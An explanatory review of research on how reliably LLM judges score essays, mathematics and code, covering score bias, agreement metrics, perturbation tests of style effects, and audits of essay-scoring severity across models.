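# How LLM judges behave on subjective and objective tasks: essay scoring compared with mathematics and code

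## What an LLM judge does and what makes a task subjective or objective

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to write from a very large body of text. An LLM judge is an LLM that reads an answer to a question and then scores it, compares it with another answer, or accepts or rejects it. Schools use LLM judges on student writing, and AI developers use them on the output of other models, mainly because human marking is slow and expensive. LLM judges make systematic errors. For example, extra length, an emotional tone or an invented citation can change the verdict without changing the quality of the answer. People use the same models to mark essays, where the only standard is what human graders think, and mathematics and code, where somebody can often check whether the answer is right. The models may not make the same errors on essays as they do on mathematics and code.

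### What goes in and what comes out

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) divides a scoring judge's prompt into four parts: a task description, the question with the answer to mark, a rubric (written criteria for each mark) and, optionally, a reference answer, which is a model solution or a key. Some prompts also include a few examples with their marks (*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, 2025). Others contain much less, such as one essay prompt tested in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), which gives only a scale from 1 to 6 without describing what each score means.

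An LLM judge can score a single answer (pointwise judging), choose between two answers (pairwise judging), or label an answer "correct" or "incorrect". *The Format is the Filter* (2026) compares four formats: accept or reject, a 5-point scale, a 100-point scale, and a choice between two answers with five possible verdicts. Each format loses some information. For example, an accept/reject judge cannot separate a good answer from an excellent one, and a pairwise judge can prefer the better of two bad answers without indicating that both are bad. The subject does not determine the form of the output. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge uses a reference answer and a rubric to give partial credit for a student's written mathematics, much as it would for an essay.

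An LLM judge's scores can depend heavily on what information it is given. OpenAI's GPT-4o changed 46% of its scores on one set of 2,780 responses when Li and colleagues added a reference answer to the prompt. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) suggests that whether such changes are improvements depends on whether the reference is correct. On school and textbook physics questions, the average marking error of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 13.1% of the available marks with no solution and 8.3% with the official one. With a deliberately false solution, the error rose to 38.1% because the judges relied on the reference instead of checking the physics.

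### Does a correct answer exist, and can the judge reach it?

*CompassVerifier* (2025) calls judging objective when the judge compares an answer with a known correct one, and subjective when there is no such answer to compare with. It also counts finding mistakes in a chain of reasoning as subjective. By this definition, marking a proof without a model solution is subjective, like marking an essay, even though the proof's validity doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It is better to ask separately whether a correct answer exists and whether the judge can work it out with what it has.

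Whether a correct answer exists depends on the criterion, not on how hard the criterion is to apply. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) contrasts two rules that a company might have to follow. A few lines of code can settle whether the company keeps its logs for twenty-four months, but no amount of code can settle whether a disclosure is "adequate". The log rule is still objective if checking the logs is tedious, and the disclosure rule is still subjective if any reader can see that a particular disclosure is inadequate. An essay rubric usually mixes objective criteria, such as "cites at least three sources", with subjective ones, such as "argues persuasively".

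Careful graders can disagree on criteria of the second kind without any of them being wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating is reasonable for the same item. A rater who thinks both "toxic" and "not toxic" are defensible must still choose one, and the usual practice is to pool the raters' choices into a single label and treat it as the truth. Essay marking works the same way. From here on, "subjective" describes a task on which competent graders can reasonably disagree, so that their pooled judgement is the only standard available.

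Whether a task is objective is separate from whether the judge can work out the correct answer. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) comes close to isolating the effect of the judge's ability, because it compares marking with and without an answer key on the same objective questions. The researchers wrote 755 questions about a type of solar cell and computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then marked 4,530 answers under both conditions. With the key, it accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of the correct ones. Without the key, it accepted 11.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of the correct ones.

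*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple model in which a judge without an answer key works out its own answer and accepts any answer that matches. Suppose a question has *k* possible answers, and the judge finds the right one with probability *c* and is equally likely to choose any of the wrong ones when it errs. It then accepts a correct answer with probability *c* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1). With four options and *c* = 0.7, these probabilities are 70% and 10%, so the verdict is useful. With *c* = 0.25, which is no better than guessing, both are 25% and the verdict carries no information. The paper limits the model to questions with a single answer. A judge can also sometimes reject a solution without being able to solve the problem, for example because the units are wrong.

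Five cases show how the two questions come apart.

| Case | Does a correct answer exist? | Can the judge reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equation with a key | Yes | Yes, by comparing the result with the key |
| Olympiad proof, no model solution | Yes: the proof is valid or it is not | Only if the judge can check every step |
| Program with tests | Yes, as far as the tests cover the task | Yes, from the test results |
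| Program that the judge only reads | Yes, the same one | Only if the judge can work out what the code will do |
| Essay with a rubric | Only as the pooled view of competent graders | It can come near that view, but nothing in the prompt settles the mark |

The difference between the equation and the proof can appear in a single piece of work. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), a small model that compared only final answers agreed almost perfectly with human markers on 80 examples, while a general-purpose judge that assessed the answer and the reasoning together agreed with them poorly.

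The evidence suggests that a model essay does not help a judge score essays as much as an answer key helps it check equations. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge checked answers to factual questions with one correct answer each. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on correct and wrong answers) was 0.919 with a reference answer and 0.645 with no help. Part of that gain is mechanical, since a correct answer repeats the reference. For summaries of news articles, a reference summary led the judge to mark correct sentences as errors, probably because it was only one of many acceptable summaries. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a similar result for Kev-4B, a small "decision model" that returns a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. With a reference answer, it reached 88% accuracy on JudgeBench, a test made up largely of questions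 with checkable answers. On a test of following precise instructions, which many different replies can satisfy, it scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

### What a score is made of

A simple equation helps to keep the different kinds of error apart:

score = quality + severity + effect of surface cues + noise

Quality is the mark the answer deserves by the chosen standard. Severity is the judge's tendency to mark low or high, expressed here as a negative number for a harsh judge. A surface cue is a feature, such as tone, grammar, length or a code comment, that can sway the verdict without changing what is being marked. Noise is the variation when the same judge marks the same answer again.

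If four essays deserve 50, 60, 70 and 80 points and we ignore cues and noise, Judge A, with a severity of +5, gives them 55, 65, 75 and 85. Judge B, with a severity of −15, gives them 35, 45, 55 and 65. Both judges rank the essays in the same order, and both sets of scores correlate perfectly with true quality, but A gives every essay 20 points more than B. If the pass mark is 60, A passes three students and B passes one.

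Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve LLM judges mark Brazilian exam essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The judges' correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart.

Educational testing has a formal relative of the score equation, the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to human and LLM ratings of summaries:

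log [P(score *c* + 1) / P(score *c*)] = quality − rater severity − difficulty of the dimension − threshold

The left side is the log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores. The dimension is the aspect under review, and the threshold is how hard it is to get from one score to the next. Severity is positive for a strict rater here, so the model subtracts it. The model has no term for surface cues, so if every judge rewards length, it will count long summaries as better.

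Severity and cue effects are both biases because they push scores in a consistent direction. Noise varies randomly from score to score, so averaging reduces it, but averaging does not remove bias. If the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 6 points, averaging nine independent scores reduces that to 2 points, but judge B is still 15 points too harsh. In practice, Sunkavalli found that repeated calls made a judge's score more stable but not as accurate as a second trained human marker's.

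### Measuring agreement with a standard

Essay studies mostly report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It builds on Cohen's kappa, which *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) gives as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). QWK also takes account of how far apart two scores are, by squaring the distance:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

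The chance figure is the average squared difference when every human mark is paired with every judge mark, whichever essay they belong to. If human graders give four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a six-point scale, and a judge gives them 3, 3, 4 and 5, the squared differences for the four essays are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. The average over all sixteen possible pairs is 2, so QWK is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875.

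If the judge instead gives the first essay a 4, two marks too high, the average squared difference rises to 1, the chance figure stays at 2, and QWK falls to 0.5. A third judge marks every essay one point too low, giving 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its average squared difference is also 1, but the chance figure is 3.5, so QWK is 0.71. The third judge is wrong about all four essays but gets a higher QWK than the judge that is wrong about only one, because it keeps the essays' order and spread.

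Studies that report QWK should therefore also report the average signed error, as Kucia and colleagues do. On one set of American school essays, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model had nearly the same QWK, 0.601 and 0.592, but one marked 0.05 points too low on average and the other marked 0.34 points too low.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the essays and not from the raters or noise. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, explains that the ICC is based on an analysis of variance, which splits the total variation into components. For judges A and B above, the essays contribute a variance of 167, the gap between the judges contributes 200, and noise contributes nothing, so the ICC is 167/367, or about 0.45. Another version leaves out the gap between the judges, on the view that only the order matters, and gives exactly 1, so readers need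 to know which version was used to interpret an ICC.

For verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect", two rates do most of the work: the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (its sensitivity) and the share of wrong answers that it rejects (its specificity). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show what they do to a reported result:

reported accuracy = sensitivity × true accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy)

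Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right will have 45 correct and 15 wrong answers accepted, for a reported score of 60. A model that gets 90 right will score 84. The weaker model's score is too high and the stronger model's is too low, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 24.

A single accuracy figure can hide a judge's errors. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs check written feedback on students' faulty programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with those rates would be right about 91% of the time, and one that accepted everything would be right about 92.5% of the time. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can also cancel out. In one condition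 of the solar-cell study, Claude Opus 5.5 reported an overall accuracy of 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, even though it rejected a third of the correct answers.

These figures cannot be converted into one another, so a QWK of 0.6 on essays and an accuracy of 90% on equations do not show that a judge is better at equations.

### The perturbation test

One way around this is to compare a judge with itself. In a perturbation test, researchers change only a surface cue in an answer, have the judge mark it again, and treat the difference as bias. The quality and severity terms in the score equation are the same both times, so they cancel. The difference is therefore the effect of the cue plus some noise, and averaging over many answers reduces the noise. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) popularized the method under the name CALM, with twelve kinds of bias and a "robustness rate", the share of verdicts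 that stay the same.

That rate includes noise as well as bias. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) therefore also sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition. If 12 of 100 verdicts change after the edit and 9 of 100 change on repetition, the excess is 3 of 100. The correction matters because five LLM judges from 2026 repeated only 91% to 98% of their own verdicts on a varied set of user questions.

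In pairwise tests, the effect of a cue also depends on which answer gets it. Lukassen and colleagues found that decision models tend to avoid answers with an invented citation. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, but fell to 41% when it was on the better one. Testing the citation only on the worse answer would have made this bias look like an improvement.

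A judge can pass the test and still score answers poorly. A judge that gives every answer 70 points passes because its scores never change in response to a cue, and judge B's harshness does not affect the result. This is why *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports accuracy on the unedited answers separately from susceptibility to bias.

The weakest point is the assumption that the edit does not change the answer's quality. This is fairly safe when a fixed sentence is added outside the answer, but much less so when another model rewrites the answer. In the test of emotional tone by Lukassen and colleagues, rewriting the better answer lowered the typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. But both answers in each pair reached the right result and differed only in clarity and coherence, and an emotional rewrite may well make an answer less clear. They acknowledge that the experiment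 does not show how much of the drop is due to tone. Human readers can check whether rewriting has lowered quality, as six graduate students did for *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) by comparing 500 rewritten answers with the originals.

When an equation has an answer key, the correct verdict stays the same as long as the result does, however oddly the solution is worded. An essay has no single result that determines its mark, and its rubric may include tone and grammar, so a lower mark for a clumsy rewrite could be correct.

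## One experiment across mathematics, code and essays: what writing style does to the mark

In March 2026, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw published a perturbation test covering mathematics, programming and essays. Their two LLM judges took marks off essays for informal or ungrammatical writing but mostly did not do so for mathematics and programming. The researchers call this a "subjectivity gradient", meaning that style matters more as the task becomes more subjective. The judges, instructions and scale were the same for all three subjects, so the penalties are directly comparable.

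### Sixty questions and 180 rewritten answers

The researchers used 20 questions per subject, each with a synthetic student answer. They made three more versions of each answer, intending to change only the style: one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with non-native phrasing. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B then marked the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers told both judges to consider only whether the content was correct, and included the line "Do NOT penalize for informal language or non-standard English" in the prompt.

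The penalty is the mark for the original answer minus the mark for the altered one, averaged over the 20 questions.

| Change | Essays, Llama | Essays, Qwen | Mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 | None significant (Llama in mathematics: 0.35) |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 | Significant only for Qwen in mathematics: 0.40 |
| Grammar errors | Significant, at least 0.30 | 0.30 | None significant |

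The experiment included 18 tests, one for each combination of two judges, three subjects and three style changes. A result counts as significant if a penalty at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when style made no difference. All six essay tests were significant, compared with one of the 12 mathematics and code tests. The researchers compare Llama's penalty of 1.90 points to the difference between a B+ and a C+.

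### Average penalty and effect size

The effect sizes for essays ran from 0.64 to 4.25. The measure is Cohen's *d*, in a version for paired marks:

*d* = average penalty / standard deviation of the penalties

A large *d* can therefore come from a large penalty or from a very consistent one. Llama's average penalty of 1.90 points for informal essays has a *d* of 4.25, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.45 points. This would happen if 19 of the 20 essays lost exactly two points and the other lost none. Llama's average penalty of 0.35 points for informal mathematics has a *d* of only 0.26, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.35 points. This would happen if one answer lost six points, another lost one and the other 18 lost none. Other patterns could give the same figures, but with a spread this large, the judge can't have taken a similar amount off every mathematics answer.

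Whether a result is significant depends on *d* and the number of questions. In a standard paired *t*-test with 20 questions, any *d* above about 0.47 is significant. This is why Qwen's average loss of 0.30 points for grammar errors in essays counts as a bias, while Llama's larger average loss of 0.35 for informal mathematics does not. If six of the 20 essays each lost one point, for example, the average loss would be 0.30 and *d* would be 0.64.

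A non-significant result in mathematics is weak evidence that there is no penalty. The 95% confidence interval for Llama's informal mathematics penalty runs from about −0.3 to 1.0, so the true penalty could be close to a full point. The interval for informal essays runs from about 1.7 to 2.1, well above the one for mathematics, which supports the claim that Llama penalized informal language more in essays than in mathematics. Qwen's essay penalty for grammar errors is too small to support the same conclusion.

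Even if neither judge had any bias in mathematics or programming, 12 independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result. Qwen's penalty for non-native phrasing in mathematics could easily be such a false positive. Jadhav and colleagues report no correction for multiple tests.

Soumik (2026) used the Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons in *Judging the Judges*, which compares ways to reduce bias in five LLM judges. The correction sets the strictest threshold for the result with the smallest *p*-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. Five of his 20 comparisons were significant before the correction and three after it. In the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, the weakest essay effect (*d* = 0.64) has a *p*-value of about 0.01, and the correction would require about 0.004. That effect would no longer be significant, but Llama's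 penalty for informal essays would remain so by a wide margin.

### Is subjectivity the cause?

Even where the difference between subjects is real, subjectivity may not explain it, because the subjects also differ in how much prose an answer contains. An essay is all prose, so a rewrite can alter every sentence. A worked equation or a short program may have only a few sentences to alter, so the judge sees much less informal language. This explanation would also fit the reported order, with essays first, mathematics second and programming last. Subjectivity doesn't obviously explain why mathematics comes before programming, since both have correct answers. Some of the essay penalty may also be legitimate, since an essay's quality can include its style.

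The mathematics marks are also subject to a ceiling effect. Most were close to 10, the top of the scale, which can hide a penalty. Suppose a judge would give a correct solution 12 if the scale allowed it, and informal language would lower that to 10.5. Both versions get 10, so the measured penalty is zero. The same penalty would lower an essay's mark from 8 to 6.5.

The judges' mathematics marks also did not correlate with the human marks. All the human marks were between 7 and 10, and a narrow range makes any correlation hard to find. But the judges may also have given almost every mathematics answer a high mark without noticing the differences the human markers saw. A judge like that would pass a perturbation test without marking well.

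Because the experiment used only good answers, it measures how much a good answer loses through poor style, but not how much a wrong answer gains through good style. The second error is probably more serious in mathematics and code. A judge that is fair to correct but clumsily written proofs could still accept a false proof that is well written.

*Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, by Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, offers some evidence on mathematics answers whose marks had plenty of room to rise. The study used 394 written explanations by real students, mostly from schools in the southern United States, that contained a grammatical feature of African American Vernacular English. One of the researchers changed that feature to standard English by hand, for example "you is adding" to "you are adding", and GPT-4o marked both versions from 0 to 4.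 The average mark was about 1.4. The original wording scored 0.02 points lower than the standard English version, with a confidence interval from 0.13 lower to 0.09 higher. On the nine-point range that Jadhav and colleagues used, the largest penalty in that interval would be about 0.3 points.

This is better evidence that style has little effect on mathematics marks, although the edits were much lighter. The researchers changed only one kind of feature in each answer and left spelling mistakes and other dialect features in place. At least one edit also reversed the student's meaning. The student wrote that "no one can't pay no more than 12$", which in this dialect means that nobody can pay more than $12, but the corrected version means that anyone can.

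Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge that their answers were synthetic, that they tested only two open models, and that 20 questions per subject may be too few to detect small biases. They also acknowledge that they set the human marks themselves instead of using independent graders, and that they applied the same changes to every answer, while real students at different levels make different mistakes. They still recommend that schools restrict automatic LLM grading to objective assessments, "where bias is demonstrably minimal". That goes further than their results allow, because the experiment included no wrong answers and its confidence intervals in mathematics were wide.

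### Results from newer judges

The experiment used Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which were already old when it came out. Nobody seems to have repeated it on models from 2026, but two studies of newer judges test parts of the claim on subjective tasks.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a scoring system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. It marks short written answers about workplace and study dilemmas, such as how two friends who lead a project could have worked better with their group. The task is subjective, and the standard is the marks that trained human raters gave on a scale from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan chose 545 answers from across the range of marks and replaced, deleted or inserted characters at random. With 30% of the characters affected, "spelling errors" became "speloiVg errgprs", yet the average mark fell only from 3.11 to 2.98. At 40%, when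 the text was close to random letters, it fell to 2.24.

A drop of 0.13 is about 3% of that scale, while Llama's penalty for informal essays was about 21% of its scale. The effect sizes are not comparable, because Walsh and Ivan appear to divide by the spread of the marks rather than the spread of the differences.

Walsh and Ivan's result counts against the idea that style simply matters more as tasks become more subjective, since their subjective task showed almost no penalty for very bad spelling. The system's design is probably part of the reason. They built it to ignore writing quality, which the test isn't meant to measure. Its language models look for specific behaviour, such as a suggestion for resolving a conflict, and a separate statistical model turns those findings into a mark. Wording could still affect the mark, as adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental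 raised the average to 3.28.

The other study concerns peer review, where judging a paper's merit is at least as subjective as marking an essay. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, took 504 papers submitted to a major AI conference and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in several styles. Six LLM judges then reviewed the versions separately. Whether the writing was typical of native or non-native speakers made no significant difference to any judge's scores. GPT-5.5, for example, scored the native version higher for 17% of papers, the non-native version higher for 14%, and the two equally for the rest.

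All six judges gave higher scores to papers that stated their findings confidently than to papers that hedged them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the confident version of 40% of the papers and the hedged version of 6%. For 21% of the papers, its score was above the acceptance threshold only when the wording was confident. Every judge except Gemini 3.5 Flash also favored confident wording among papers that the conference had rejected, so on this subjective task such wording helped weaker work too.

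These results do not directly contradict the essay penalties. The non-native versions were still grammatical, professional English, so the study did not test slang or mistakes. Hedging is arguably more than style, because a reader could reasonably take a heavily hedged paper to be claiming less. The hedged versions had about 14 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. Still, the results suggest that "style" is too broad a category, because with newer judges, how confidently a paper is written can greatly affect the mark on a task where non-native phrasing hardly affects it.

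### The instruction to ignore style

Llama and Qwen penalized the essays even though the prompt instructed them not to. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that instructions cannot remove the bias because it comes from associations between style and quality that the models learned in training. But both judges received the instruction throughout, so there is no way to tell whether it had no effect or reduced the penalty from, say, four points to two. The instruction may also have been hard to follow for essays, because "content correctness" has a much less clear meaning for a persuasive essay than for an equation.

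Other experiments show that instructions can change how much a judge relies on style. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried the reverse instruction on 126 papers, telling three judges to give substantial weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then favoured the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, up from 1.3 times in the main experiment. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the ratio rose from 0.9 to 4.3. These judges could evidently distinguish the two styles and had been giving the difference little weight.

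*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tested instructions meant to reduce bias. Naming and describing the bias in the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemma 4 26B, a small Google model, from 51% to 75% on a test of authority bias, the tendency to be swayed by an answer's appeal to authority. Having the model criticize its first verdict and then judge again raised its accuracy on a test of length bias from 76% to 92%. These results contradict the claim that prompts cannot correct a judge's biases, at least for some newer models. Neither test concerned informal language, so these methods might not remove the penalty that Jadhav and colleagues found.

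A higher mark after an instruction does not prove that the instruction removed a bias. When Siedahmed and colleagues told GPT-4o not to penalize dialect, the marks for the original answers rose by 0.34 points, but the marks for the edited answers, which contained less dialect, also rose by 0.26. The new prompt had also changed the rubric to require only complete and correct work for full marks, instead of a complete explanation. The easier rubric could account for most of the rise.

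### An experiment that would settle more

A better test would vary an answer's quality and style independently. For each subject, researchers would need correct and wrong answers to both easy and hard questions, with each answer in a plain and a polished version. That makes eight combinations per subject and 24 in all. "Hard" should mean hard for the judge, which researchers could check by having it answer the questions. Essays aren't correct or wrong in the same sense, so independent graders would have to pick out strong and weak ones.

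Comparing easy and hard questions would separate two explanations that the original experiment does not. If the effect of polish depends on how subjective the task is, it should be small in mathematics whether the question is easy or hard. If it depends on whether the judge can work out the answer, it should be small for easy mathematics and large for hard mathematics, especially for wrong answers. Half of the trials should omit the instruction to ignore style, and the judge should mark some answers twice to measure noise.

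Such an experiment would also have to be much larger. If penalties vary as much as Llama's did for informal mathematics, it would need about 160 questions for an 80% chance of detecting an average penalty of 0.3 points. With 20 questions, it would have the same chance only if the average penalty were about 0.9 points.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) already implements part of this design. It paired right and wrong answers to chat, mathematics and programming questions and presented each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. It tested reward models, which are trained to give answers a numerical score, mostly for use in training other models. Reward models are closely related to LLM judges, but most do not follow a marking prompt. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the benchmark to study reward models that score answers by length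 or formatting instead of content.

The table shows how often three of the reward models chose the right answer. The first figure in each cell is for pairs where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, and the second is for pairs where the right answer did. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Chat | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 34% / 95% | 28% / 88% | 31% / 76% |
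| Nemotron-340B | 52% / 86% | 43% / 76% | 49% / 69% |
| InternLM2-20B | 24% / 92% | 67% / 65% | 37% / 76% |

For Skywork-Reward, which had the best overall score in the study, style mattered about as much in mathematics as in chat. When the wrong solution looked better, the model chose the right one only 28% of the time, so style can sway a judge even on an objective subject. InternLM2 showed no style effect in mathematics and a very large one in chat, so a result from one or two models may not hold for others.

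These figures do not refute the subjectivity gradient, because all three subjects, including chat, had correct answers. The wrong chat answers contained factual errors, such as describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum entanglement instead of superposition. Nothing in the benchmark resembles an essay. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and current judges are much better at mathematics and programming.

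The strength of the style change also differed between subjects. On average, the most elaborate version of a right answer was about ten times as long as the short version in chat, but only 2.3 times as long in mathematics and 1.3 times as long in programming. That may be why style affected Skywork-Reward least in programming, even though the model was worst at telling right from wrong there, choosing the right program only 57% of the time when both answers had the same style.

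Soumik found a strong preference for formatting in prompted judges too, including the same Llama 3.3 70B that Jadhav and colleagues used. He gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one formatted, and let them call a tie. His bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.40 for Llama, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two human readers, given 30 of the pairs, chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The answers in each pair differed only in style, so the test doesn't show whether this preference would outweigh a mistake in a proof or a program.

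## Essay scoring: human marks as the standard and how judges depart from them

Human marks are the only standard for essays, and their quality depends on how many people read each essay and how disagreements between readers were handled.

### How an essay gets its mark

TOEFL, a test of English for people who want to study at English-speaking universities, has one of the more careful marking procedures. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) describes how it was applied to 12,100 essays from 2006 and 2007. At least two trained raters marked each essay from 1 to 5. If their marks were no more than a point apart, the testing company averaged them, so a 3 and a 4 became 3.5. If the marks were further apart, a third rater adjudicated. Adjudication produces a single mark, but it doesn't show that the rater who disagreed was wrong.

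Other standards are weaker. University essays often have a single marker, and some public collections of essays don't record who marked them or how.

The best figures on human agreement here come from ASAP, a collection of American school essays with two independent marks each. On the four ASAP tasks that Sunkavalli used, the correlation between the two trained raters was between 0.62 and 0.77. Their average marks differed by about 1% of the scale, so neither was noticeably harsher. They still disagreed about individual essays, with a root-mean-square gap of 0.63 points on one task marked from 1 to 6.

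Disagreement between human raters limits how closely any judge can match their marks. Suppose each rater's mark is the essay's quality plus independent noise. If the correlation between two raters is *r*, a judge that knew the exact quality would correlate with either of them at √*r*. With *r* = 0.7, that is 0.84. Averaging the two raters' marks removes some noise and raises the limit to √(2*r*/(1 + *r*)), or about 0.91. A judge can therefore agree with a rater better than a second rater does, by being less noisy. This happened on one ASAP task, where the best judge reached 0.69 and the second human 0.62. Under these assumptions, any taste the raters share counts as quality, so if both reward length, length is part of the true mark.

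### Twelve judges and the same essays

Sunkavalli's audit, from August 2026, is the most thorough study of LLM judges as essay raters. It was pre-registered, so the hypotheses and analysis were fixed before the data came in, which makes selective reporting harder. The 2,377 essays comprised 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 English essays from ASAP. Twelve judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba marked each Portuguese essay three times, and eleven of them did the same for the English essays. All twelve are older than today's best models.

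ENEM awards up to 200 points, in steps of 40, for each of five competencies. On average, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. Their correlations with the human marks were 0.50 and 0.53, so someone choosing a judge by correlation alone would miss the 219-point gap between their average scores. That gap averages 44 points per competency, which is more than a full step.

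The human marks for the ENEM essays came from websites that correct practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual markers, so it is uncertain how harsh any judge is in absolute terms. This uncertainty doesn't affect the 219-point gap between judges, because the human marks cancel when one judge is compared with another.

On the ASAP tasks, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with about 1% for the two human raters. Eleven judges naturally spread out more than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the judges as among the human raters. The likely reason is that exam boards train their raters on sample essays until they use the scale in the same way, whereas these judges had only a written rubric.

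Differences in judges' severity accounted for 17% of the variation in the ENEM marks. Another 14% came from judges disagreeing about particular essays, after allowing for each judge's severity. This disagreement is harder to deal with because a fixed adjustment to each judge's marks can't remove it.

### New versions and repeated marking

The audit included five pairs of older and newer models. In every pair, severity changed by more than chance would explain.

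| Change of model | Average change in ENEM marks |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school switched its essay scoring from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between one year and the next, its average would fall by 133 points even if its students wrote just as well. Model updates don't consistently make scoring harsher or more lenient, and the two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions.

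Sunkavalli wrongly predicted that such changes would shift severity without affecting agreement with human marks. QWK clearly changed in four of the five pairs, so a school that tracked it would have had some warning, though the school could not have told from QWK whether the new marks were too high or too low.

Having a judge mark an essay several times reduces only the noise in its marks, and in the ENEM data severity was the larger problem. Differences in severity between judges had a standard deviation of 64 points, compared with about 43 for the noise in a single mark. Nine of the twelve judges met the audit's consistency threshold with a single reading. Even with three readings, the best judge's marks were further from a trained rater's than a second trained rater's were on three of the four ASAP tasks. On the task marked from 1 to 6, the judge's typical error was 0.85 points, compared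 with 0.63 for the second rater.

### The halo result that reversed

When a judge marks five competencies in one reply, its general impression of the essay may affect all five sub-scores. This halo effect is hard to measure because good writers tend to do well on most competencies, so their sub-scores should be similar anyway. Sunkavalli therefore used the many-facet Rasch model to predict each sub-score and counted correlations between the prediction errors for different competencies as halo.

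In the pre-registered comparison, the judges' average halo was 0.26 on ENEM, and the human raters' was 0.15 on ASAP. The difference only just exceeded the required margin of 0.10, and the comparison was also between Portuguese and English essays marked on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had eleven judges score each trait separately on essays from the two ASAP tasks where human raters had done the same, and analysed the human and judge scores together.

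| ASAP task | Median halo of the judges | Halo of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Task 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Task 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Now the humans showed more halo than the typical judge. Their marks had not changed, but their halo had been between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model was fitted to human marks alone. Because the measure changes this much depending on who else is in the analysis, it can't establish whether LLMs have more or less halo than people. Sunkavalli leaves the question open and discloses running the second check only after knowing the result of the first.

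### Weak essays marked up, strong essays marked down

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had two ChatGPT models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria under four prompting conditions. In seven of the eight combinations of model and prompting condition, the average overall mark was above the human average of 66.1, though in one of those seven the difference was not significant. Times Higher Education's article on the study, *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (August 2026), mentions a gap of 40 marks out of 100 between an AI mark and a human one, but that gap was on a single criterion, organization. The largest gap in an overall mark was 24.

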